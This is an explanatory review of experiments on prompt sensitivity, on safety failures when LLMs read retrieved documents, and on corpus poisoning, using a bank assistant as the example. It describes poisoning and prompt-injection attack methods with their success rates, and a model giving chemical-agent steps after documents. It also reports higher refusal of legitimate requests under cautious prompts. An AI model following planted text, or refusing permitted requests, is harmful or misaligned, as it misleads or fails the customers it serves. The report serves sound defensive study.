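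Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for why equivalent prompts can lead to different answers. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the vectors inside a model for two prompts with the same meaning, and let *p*(*y* | *h*) be the probability of the right next token *y*. For small differences,

|log *p*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *p*(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

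The first factor on the right measures how steeply the output responds to a change in the vector, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, that distance grew from nearly 0 to about 70 as the text passed through the layers, whereas it would have shrunk if the model treated equivalent prompts alike. A high upper limit allows a large change in the output but doesn't require one, though sensitivity did fall when Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to match at a chosen layer. Their largest model had four billion parameters, so the explanation may not carry over to frontier models.

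No method yet reliably predicts which wordings will fail. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, generated nine variations of each of 11,469 questions for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo. They tested methods for predicting whether a model would answer a given version correctly. On trivia questions, the best method was right about 66% of the time. Asking the models themselves to make this prediction gave 47 to 52% accuracy, roughly the same as chance.

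One of their examples also shows how easily a supposed paraphrase can change a question's meaning. The original question asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the reworded one asked at which "geographical location". Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. The model's answer is defensible for the reworded question, though poor for the original.

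### Edits that change the instructions

Most research on prompt sensitivity rewords prompts while trying to keep their meaning the same, but deployers usually edit a prompt because they want different behaviour. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes one such edit. The team running a trial of a career-reflection assistant rewrote its system prompt after participants found the assistant repetitive. The old prompt told the assistant to collect at least fifteen responses per session and write a summary. The new one limited replies to one or two sentences, asked for gentle challenges and left the summary to the participant, but kept the safety scripts. The two prompts were used with different participants, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the edit.

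Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, isolated the effect of editing a system prompt. They gave six models tools for tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then made requests designed to get the models to misuse those tools, for example by retrieving patient records. They tested each model with three system prompts: a basic one, the same prompt with three added sentences about checking authorisation and protecting personal data, and the same prompt with three added sentences about using tools proactively. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action, with roughly 750 runs per cell.

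| Model | Basic prompt | Safety sentences added | Tool-use sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

With the basic prompt, the five models other than Claude scored within 12 points of one another. Adding the three safety sentences changed each of their scores by 17 to 42 points. In this test, adding those sentences therefore changed the score more than switching among the five models would have, though switching from any of them to Claude would have changed it even more.

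A run in which the model used no tools automatically counted as safe, so the percentages reflect how often models used tools as well as their judgement. Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs with the basic prompt. The sentences encouraging tool use raised DeepSeek's percentage from 21% to 50%, mainly because it unexpectedly used fewer tools. They lowered the percentage for every other model. The same edit may therefore have the opposite effect after a change of model.

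Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether prompts make models better at recognising unsafe requests or only quicker to refuse. They wrote 72 short system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering directly, and tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. Then

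*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. All 13 models had a lower *c* under prompts that put refusing first (0.302 on average) than under prompts that put answering first (0.553 on average). The type of prompt had only small and inconsistent effects on *d*′.

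For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, which is typical of these results, that fall in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A bank that tells its assistant to be more cautious should therefore expect it to turn away more legitimate customers, and needs to test the edit with safe requests as well as unsafe ones.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt in this experiment. After allowing for the other factors, the model accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in *d*′ and the type of prompt for 8%. For *c*, the figures were 94% and 29%, which add up to more than 100% because each is calculated separately. The conclusion is less certain for the three frontier models, which each received only 28 to 30 requests.

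How the effect of a prompt edit compares with that of a new model thus depends on what the bank measures. A short instruction can greatly change how often a model uses a tool and can make it refuse more readily, but it does much less to improve the model's ability to tell a dangerous request from a safe one.

### Short test prompts and long real ones

Experiments that test edits to long system prompts on current frontier models are hard to find. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested recent models, but with short prompts. Usama and Chang used prompts as short as "You are an AI", which is far shorter than the chat assistant prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected.

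Rewording a sentence may have less effect when thousands of other words surround it, or more if the new wording conflicts with another instruction or weakens one that another team relies on. Live systems provide some evidence, such as an instruction about verbosity in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, but controlled experiments would have to change one instruction at a time within a full production prompt. Until such experiments exist, a bank can't use the published spreads to estimate the effect of its own edit.

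## Experiments that add ordinary documents

Several experiments have tested whether a model that is safe on its own stays safe when it is given harmless documents that nobody has planted or tampered with. A bank that has tested its model for safety and checked its documents for harmful content might reasonably expect the two to be safe together.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model first answered from its own knowledge, then was given five paragraphs from English Wikipedia and told to use only those. A keyword search had picked the paragraphs from about 20 million. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. Letting the models use their own knowledge alongside the paragraphs made almost no difference.

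Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them, and those answers spread from seven of the 16 categories of harm to all 16.

The passages themselves don't seem to be the main cause of the unsafe answers. Wikipedia has articles on subjects such as famous malware, but after two models and a manual check had screened them, only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

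| Model | No documents | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is the average of the last two columns, weighted by how often each case occurred:

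0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About four fifths of the unsafe answers therefore followed safe passages. Even a perfect review of the documents would have lowered the rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B scored the same without documents, so a bank comparing them on that test would have had no reason to prefer either. With safe passages attached, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers about eleven times as often as Claude.

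### How a safe passage leads to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and found two patterns. In some answers, the model used a harmless fact for a harmful purpose. One request was for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, and the search returned passages on the history of car chases. A model turned a description of how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to get away.

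In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, although it was instructed to use only the documents and had not given those details without them. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse direct questions but doesn't cover summarising passages, though they did not test this. They found that a single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, and that more passages tended to make it worse.

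Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception, since safe passages slightly lowered its rate of unsafe answers. To find out why, the researchers asked all eleven models harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it failed to find the answer in them. The other ten models answered at least 63% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. Gemma looked safe partly because it was bad at using documents, which is another reason to test with harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

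### Separating the answer from the topic

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separately tests the effects of documents that answer a harmful question and documents that are only related to it. The researchers wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and put 346 of them to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received the questions with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with related articles that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles on subjects such as birds and climate change. The researchers supplied the articles directly, so a poor search could not make a model look safe.

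The table shows how often the models gave the dangerous information. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers and agreed with human markers on at least 95% of a sample of 100.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
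| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated safety judges also rated the answers by majority vote. They flagged fewer answers as harmful, but again every model's rate of harmful answers was highest when the documents contained the answer and lowest with unrelated articles. Related articles raised Qwen's rate clearly and Phi's slightly compared with no documents, but didn't raise the other three models' rates. Qwen refused one question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related articles, it noted that they didn't contain the information and then listed the steps anyway.

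These results confirm that a model's safety score without documents poorly predicts how it behaves with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe whether it was given the answer or related articles. They also qualify the earlier finding, because related articles without the answer clearly increased harm in only one of the five models.

The two experiments' results may differ because Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded related articles that contained even part of the answer, whereas some passages An and colleagues counted as safe may have helped a little with the answers. Many of the newer questions also ask for specific facts that a small model may not have learned, so it has less to reveal.

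The low figures for unrelated articles are less reassuring than they look, because the only stated reason for many of the refusals behind them was that the documents lacked the information. Such refusals may disappear once someone adds a relevant document.

Even web pages that warn against harm can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and had eight open models fetch a page before answering. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with off-topic pages, 2.25 with pages that opposed the harmful act and 2.91 with pages that most directly enabled it. In one case, a Qwen model that had refused to write a bomb threat without a page wrote one after fetching evacuation instructions for fire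 wardens.

The importance of the topic counts against a stronger claim by Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, that retrieval makes models less safe largely regardless of what they retrieve. They gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the web and found that refusals fell. On one set of questions about stereotypes, Llama 3.2's refusal rate dropped from 80% to 50% with Wikipedia, and safety instructions brought it back to 78%. Gemma's dropped from 96% to 52%, and the same instructions raised it only to 63%. They based their claim on finding that the effect changed little when they retrieved more documents or improved the search, but those variations still brought back documents related to the question. In both experiments that used unrelated documents, the increase in harm disappeared.

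### Genuine documents that are out of date or disagree

Few customers ask a bank's assistant about chemical weapons, so it is more likely to fail by quoting a wrong charge from an old fee schedule. Recent experiments have tested this kind of error on newer models.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform rules had changed. They took questions that a model already answered correctly and attached a genuine document supporting the old answer. A Llama model then got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test with GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

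These models stopped giving the right answer even though it was in their weights. A bank's assistant is more vulnerable because its weights don't include last week's change to a charge. Unless the search also returns the new schedule of charges, the model has no information that contradicts the old one.

In the same experiment, changing the current date shown with an old document barely changed the models' answers, so they rarely inferred from the date that the document had expired. When the input also stated when the guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the layout. Smaller models improved less. A bank that has to keep an old fee schedule in its corpus should therefore take the simple precaution of writing the expiry date into the text.

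Tests with accurate documents can hide large differences between models. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions along with documents written from the test material. With correct documents, every model scored between 98.6% and 100%. The researchers then made faulty versions of the documents to imitate the errors that build up in real collections.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Wrong documents | Correct and faulty mixed |
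|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

Qwen3 beat Claude Opus 4.6 both without documents and with correct ones, but scored 45 points lower when the documents asserted a wrong answer. A bank that tested the models only under the first two conditions would have missed this.

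Typing errors in numbers lowered accuracy much less, to between 87.7% and 97%. But those documents still identified the correct option by its letter, so the result doesn't show that a bank's system would do as well. In a fee schedule the number is the answer, and if a digit is wrong, the model has nothing else to go on. The documents were also artificial, so the table is better evidence of how models compare than of how often a real system would fail.

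Documents that are sound individually can also cause errors together. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) had five models answer questions about medicines using genuine medical abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, then compared the answers with official Australian leaflets. The answers were less accurate and less consistent when the abstracts contradicted one another. A reviewer who approves documents one at a time cannot see these contradictions.

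### Old models, uncertain judges and a public encyclopaedia

None of the safety experiments covers a frontier model released in 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from tests of six closed models. Pages opposing harm made all six more harmful, but the scores for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model changed by less than 0.1 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The safety problem may therefore be small in some current models, but the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that wrong or outdated documents still mislead much newer ones.

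The size of the safety effect also depends on automated judges. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 disagreed with a second judge on 15% of answers, which is more than the whole increase for Llama-3-8B. Random mistakes can't explain that increase, since the same judge flagged only 0.3% of the model's answers when it had no documents. But most of those answers were refusals, which are easy to judge, and a long summary on an alarming subject is easier to flag by mistake. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, agreement between pairs of judges was only moderate to substantial (kappa between 0.47 and 0.66), though all the judges showed broadly the same trends.

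Wikipedia is a rough stand-in for a bank's files, since it covers explosives and poisons and fee schedules don't. The results for unrelated documents suggest that a fee schedule won't make an assistant more willing to discuss bombs. The risk is greater for documents whose subject is close to something harmful. For example, a fraud team's guide to common scams is relevant to someone planning a scam.

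What counts as harm also depends on the deployment. An and colleagues included tailored financial advice among their 16 categories, but a bank may want its assistant to give some. The bank has to write its own list of requests that the assistant should refuse.

### Why the combination needs its own test

Inspecting the model and the documents separately is not enough, because the experiments show that the whole system can fail when neither is faulty on its own. Llama-3-8B passed a safety test and the passages passed a safety check, but the model gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of harmful questions when it was given those passages. GPT-5.5 could answer medical questions correctly on its own, but it gave wrong answers when it was given authentic documents.

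A stricter check of the documents doesn't solve this. When Nawal and colleagues ran a safety filter over the pages alone, it flagged only 39.4% of those that most directly enabled harm. When the filter was given each page together with the harmful request, it caught 86.1% of the pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When a neutral request to summarise the page replaced the harmful one, it caught 35%. The page was the same each time, so most of what the filter detected came from the request, and a reviewer who reads a document before release doesn't know what people will ask about it.

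The bank may rely on a filter of this kind in its live system, and documents can affect the filter too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five models as safety filters on 6,795 harmful requests. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the text that the filters read changed 10.9% of their verdicts on the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A filter that the bank approved after testing it on requests alone therefore needs testing again on the full input it will receive.

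The same test should include the system prompt. Suppose the product manager adds an instruction to follow the retrieved documents because the assistant has been inventing charges. This probably helps while the fee schedule is current, but it makes wrong answers more likely once the schedule is out of date. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, such an instruction roughly doubled the error rate. Reviewing the prompt and the schedule separately could miss this problem, because the instruction looks sensible and the schedule is a genuine document.

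Testing the model alone can also raise false alarms. An and colleagues used automated methods to find text that could be added to a question to get past Llama-3-8B's refusals when no documents were attached. Most of these attacks failed once documents were attached. A bank that tests only the bare model may miss weaknesses in the system its customers use and spend time fixing others that customers can't reach.

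The number of questions needed depends on how rare the fault is. If a system fails on a share *p* of harmful questions, a test with *n* randomly chosen ones finds no failure with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 100 questions, that probability is about 0.03% at Llama-3-8B's rate of 7.9%, but about 50% at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 0.7%. A small test can therefore rule out a bad combination but can't show that a good one is safe.

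The bank can meet the main objection, that there are too many combinations to test, by repeating only the tests that each new file affects. After each update, it can rerun the search for its test questions and compare the passages with those from the day before. If the search returns the same passages in the same order for a question, and nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the settings, the model's input is identical and the earlier result still stands. Only the other questions need new answers. A new help article on replacing a lost card might affect four questions out of several hundred, while a new model or system prompt affects them all.

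## Experiments that plant false or hostile documents

An old fee schedule misleads the bank's assistant by accident, but an attacker may also plant documents in the retrieval corpus so that the assistant gives the answers the attacker wants. This is called corpus poisoning. Suppose a fraudster wants the assistant to give the fraudster's own phone number to customers who ask how to report a stolen card. The fraudster doesn't need access to the model or the system prompt. One help article may be enough, if it gets into a wiki that thousands of employees can edit. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

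### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, identified two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retriever must select it for the targeted question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. If nothing else can produce that answer, the success rate for a single planted text is

P(selected) × P(attacker's answer | selected)

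If the retriever selects a planted text for 80% of questions, and the text sways the model in 70% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 56% of questions. A defence can work by lowering either rate.

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public question sets and, for each question, planted five texts meant to produce a false answer among 2.7 million to 8.8 million ordinary ones. The simulated attacker could not see the collection or query the retriever or the answering model. The attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions with Google's PaLM 2, and on 92% to 97% with GPT-4. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system had answered 70% to 83% correctly. A program counted any answer that contained the false one as a success. When people checked GPT-4's answers to one set, Natural Questions, they put the success rate at 92%, compared with the program's 97%.

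On Natural Questions, texts that met only one condition did worse. Those written only to be retrieved filled all five places in the model's input but produced the attacker's answer on just 3% of questions. Those that argued for the false answer, with nothing added to get them retrieved, filled about half the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. On another of the three datasets, they succeeded on every question. A false article that stays on the subject can therefore be enough, so an attacker needs little technical skill.

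A hostile document can also contain an instruction to the model instead of a false fact. This is called prompt injection. In the same experiments, planted instructions succeeded on 62% to 93% of questions. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on these systems in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* and found that attackers also try to extract private documents and bias answers against particular groups.

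Some attackers only want the assistant to stop answering. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks, three of which tried to make the system refuse particular questions. Those three succeeded on 59% to 87% of the questions they targeted in the Natural Questions dataset. At a bank, such an attack might leave customers unable to find out how to complain.

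### Attacks with a single document

An attacker may need fewer than five texts per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested two attacks that plant one text per question, using four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded on 85% to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With the same one-text limit, the main method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 52% to 69%.

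*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested planted documents that read like ordinary ones. It added one document for each of 3,452 questions to a collection of 361,000 passages, and the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against a small Llama 2 model. This rate is lower than the earlier figures partly because of stricter scoring, which counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. Under the same rules, the texts of Zou and colleagues succeeded 48.2% of the time.

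Ten people with experience in language research then rated 150 documents of each kind. They flagged 14.7% of Qian's documents as suspicious, 56.7% of those made by the earlier method, and 7.3% of genuine ones. With so few documents, the difference between the rates for Qian's documents and genuine ones could be due to chance.

Qian's attack requires access to a retriever's internal workings. When the target system used a different retriever from the one the attacker studied, the success rate fell to between 35% and 44%. In a control test, Qian removed the false claim from the planted documents and the judge still counted 21.3% of the answers as successes, so the planted claims probably didn't account for all of the 57.5% success rate.

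### Larger collections and more correct documents

Qian added Wikipedia passages to the collection to test whether a few bad documents would get lost in a large enough corpus, as a bank might hope. The test with 21 million passages used a sample of 1,500 questions.

| Passages in the collection | Planted document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
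| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Making the collection 210 times as large reduced the success rate by less than a third. Dividing the last column by the middle one gives a rough estimate of how often a planted document swayed the model's answer once the retriever had found it. That share fell from 69% to 56%, perhaps because the model also received more genuine passages on the same subject.

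Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they expanded each question set's collection with texts that gave the correct answers and repeated the attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results for Natural Questions.

| Collection | Success of the *PoisonedRAG* attack | Success of the most persistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| Some correct texts added | 11% | 50% |
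| Many correct texts added | 3% | 20% |

In the original collection, a typical search returned only one text with the correct answer, so planted texts could easily fill the other places. In the expanded collections, searches returned several correct texts, which left less room for planted ones. Expanding the collection is still an incomplete protection, because the most persistent attack succeeded on 44% of questions in the largest version of another set.

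A bank's corpus probably resembles the original collection more than the expanded ones, because a well-kept corpus states each charge in one authoritative document. The bank could protect against a planted document by adding more documents that repeat the charge, but then someone would have to update all of them whenever the charge changed. Any they missed would still state the old charge and contradict the new one.

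In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested only which documents the retriever selects, using 623 questions and two small collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents. The five documents planted for each question made up at most 0.14% of a collection, but they lowered a standard score for ranking quality by 40% to 62%, depending on the collection and the search method. With a search that combined keywords and meaning, the top ten results still included a genuine, relevant document for about 55% of questions, compared with 62% to 66% before the planting.

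The attacker didn't need to know exactly how people would phrase a question. On 162 longer questions, planted documents based on two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, rising to 89.5% with four words. This is easier in small collections, but customers' questions to a bank are also easy to predict.

### Differences between models

The attack that succeeded on 97% of questions in tests by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 62% in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the difference mainly to the language model. They also tested ten models from around the start of 2025, including GPT-4.1. All were substantially vulnerable, but Claude resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular false answer. A new model version may therefore make the same corpus more or less dangerous.

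Planted documents are least effective when the model has already learned the correct answer. Qian found that they often failed on well-established constants such as the speed of light. This resistance offers little protection for a bank's current charges or its fraud team's phone number, which the model has probably never learned. Many of these experiments also used small or old models, so their success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker would achieve against a frontier model released in 2026.

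### Rerankers and voting

Many working systems include a reranker, a model that reads each of the retriever's candidates together with the question and chooses the few that go to the language model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on ordinary examples that included no attacks. They also added the question to every candidate, so that a planted text gained no advantage by repeating it. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Natural Questions, the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%. When there was no attack, the reranker also raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%, so a bank might want one anyway.

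The protection largely disappeared when Yang and colleagues designed an attack specifically against rerankers. It succeeded on 72.2% of questions when the attacker had access to the reranker and on 63% without that access. A bank that tests its defences only against published attacks may therefore overestimate them, since a real attacker can adapt.

Another defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then takes a vote. A single planted passage can win only if the other answers disagree. In Qian's experiment, voting over five passages lowered the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%. Adding keyword search and a reranker lowered it to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long. With ten passages, the rate was 21.3% and answers took eleven times as long. Qian's control test without the false claim also produced a rate of 21.3%, so it is unclear how many real successes remained.

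Voting is much less effective against several planted documents. Yang and colleagues planted five documents per question, and RobustRAG, which votes among separate answers, lowered the success rate of their new attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%. TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages, lowered it to 48%. Answering 100 questions took 3.4 minutes without a defence, 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG and 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG.

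If the bank's fee schedule is the only document that states a charge, the right answer gets one vote, the same as the answer from a single planted document. The other passages don't state the charge, so they can't break the tie.

### What document screening catches

The simplest screen measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It catches planted texts that contain strings of odd characters but misses readable ones. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports that two kinds of readable planted text had lower average perplexity (74 and 119) than untouched documents (143) on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter lowered the *PoisonedRAG* attack's success rate only from 62% to 60%.

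Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two screens that look for text added to attract the retriever. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in every possible group of a chosen size. The system searches each set of averages separately and keeps the documents that appear most often. With five fragments in groups of three, there are

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

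groups. If the attacker's added text occupies two fragments, three groups contain both, six contain one and one contains neither. As long as a single tampered fragment is too weak to distort an average, seven of the ten groups remain sound and outvote the rest. The price is ten vectors for every document instead of one.

RAGMask hides one short stretch of a document at a time and recalculates how well the document matches the question. A large drop suggests that the hidden words were put there to get the document retrieved, so the system removes them and ranks the document again. With 20 candidate documents of 300 tokens each and ten tokens hidden at a time, the embedding model has to run 600 extra times for each question.

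Both screens reduced how often the retriever selected planted documents, across four kinds of attack. Neither can stop a document that is false but on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document saying that the capital of France is Berlin, which matches a question about the French capital because it really is on that topic. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, texts of this kind, with nothing added to make the retriever select them, succeeded on 69% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

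Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, instead screened the 50 passages that the retriever returned for each question. One filter groups the passages using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The other detects passages that begin by repeating the question. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100 questions from each of three question sets, the two filters lowered attack success from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. They took about 12 milliseconds per question. Accuracy on Natural Questions returned to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack. On questions that required evidence from several documents, it reached only 58%, compared with 74%.

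When the attacker reworded the planted texts to avoid repeating the question, 32% of attacks on Natural Questions succeeded. A third check has the language model answer from its training alone, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer. This lowered the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a separate test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check removed nothing because the model had no answer to compare with the passages. The check would probably be as ineffective against false passages about a bank's phone numbers and charges.

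Screening for overlap with the question can also discard good documents. Sung and colleagues removed documents that contained nearly all of a question's important words, which eliminated the planted ones. Without an attack, this filter barely changed ranking quality in one collection but cut it by half in the other. A stricter threshold that also removed most documents sharing only four words with the question made both collections almost useless. A bank's genuine help articles often have the customer's question as their title, so such a filter might remove the best answers first.

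A different approach is to look for the planted answer itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, calculated which words in the retrieved documents most influenced the model, and flagged an attack when the same influential words recurred across documents. In a balanced setting, the method detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of questions with honest documents. It also identified at least part of the planted answer in about 81% of attacks. In other tests, it took one to nine seconds per question, depending on the model.

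Those false alarms would make the method hard to use at a bank. If one question in 10,000 retrieved planted documents, the bank would get about nine correct alarms and 13,000 false ones per 100,000 questions. Genuine documents that agree with each other look much like planted ones, and the false alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test with 17 sets of agreeing documents. The balanced setting raises an alarm only if the same influential words recur in at least four of five documents, so it would probably miss a single planted one. The calculation needs access to the model's internal workings, which a bank that rents its model usually doesn't have.

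### Why a random audit misses planted documents

The bank could instead have people read a random sample of its documents. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains five planted ones, and auditors read 10,000. Each planted document has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one is there is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Twelve independent audits of this size, one a month, would raise it to

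1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

For a 95% chance in a single audit, people would have to read about 451,000 documents.

The auditors must also recognise a planted document. If they always did, one audit would have a 4.9% chance of exposing the attack. If they flag only 14.7% of planted documents, as Qian's annotators did, the chance falls to about 0.7%. If they also flag 7.3% of genuine documents, they will have roughly 730 false leads to investigate. Bank staff may do better because they can compare a stated charge with the official one, whereas Qian's annotators judged only whether a document looked suspicious.

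A regression test can also miss corpus poisoning, because the attack may change only the answers to targeted questions, and the test may not include any of them. The test should therefore include the questions whose answers an attacker would most like to control, such as how to report fraud or where to send a payment.

Because a planted text can affect an answer only if the retriever selects it, the bank can also sample more effectively by checking retrieved passages. It could choose its 400 most important questions and have people read the five passages that the system retrieves for each. That is at most 2,000 passages, a fifth as many as in the random audit, and they would include any planted text that affects the answers to those questions as the bank worded them. An attack may still succeed when a question is worded differently, so the bank should include several versions of the most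 sensitive questions.

### How poisoning the training data differs

An attacker can also plant documents in a model's training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that roughly 250 documents could create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Planting five texts for each of 50 questions in a retrieval corpus would also take 250 documents, but they would change specific answers in one system, whereas a backdoor would be present in every product that used the model.

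| | Retrieval corpus | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to add a file, or a public page that the system searches | A way to get text into the data before training |
| When the attack can start | Once the system has indexed the document | Once a deployer uses the trained model |
| How long it can last | Until someone removes the document | As long as the deployer uses the affected weights |
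| How to remove it | Delete the document and its vectors | Retrain the model or switch to a clean one |

Zou and colleagues argue that a model or retriever released by a large technology company can be difficult to compromise. Adding a file to a company's own collection may take no more than an employee's login, so limiting who can add documents matters as much as screening them. A bank that validates the model but not the corpus leaves unchecked the part that most outsiders, and most of its own staff, would find easier to tamper with.

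Corpus poisoning is also easier to investigate than training data poisoning. If the bank records which passages went into each answer, staff can trace a customer's complaint about a false phone number to the few passages the model read, delete the false one and test the question again. Poisoned training data leaves no readable document in the weights, and a bank that rents its model usually can't search the data its vendor used.

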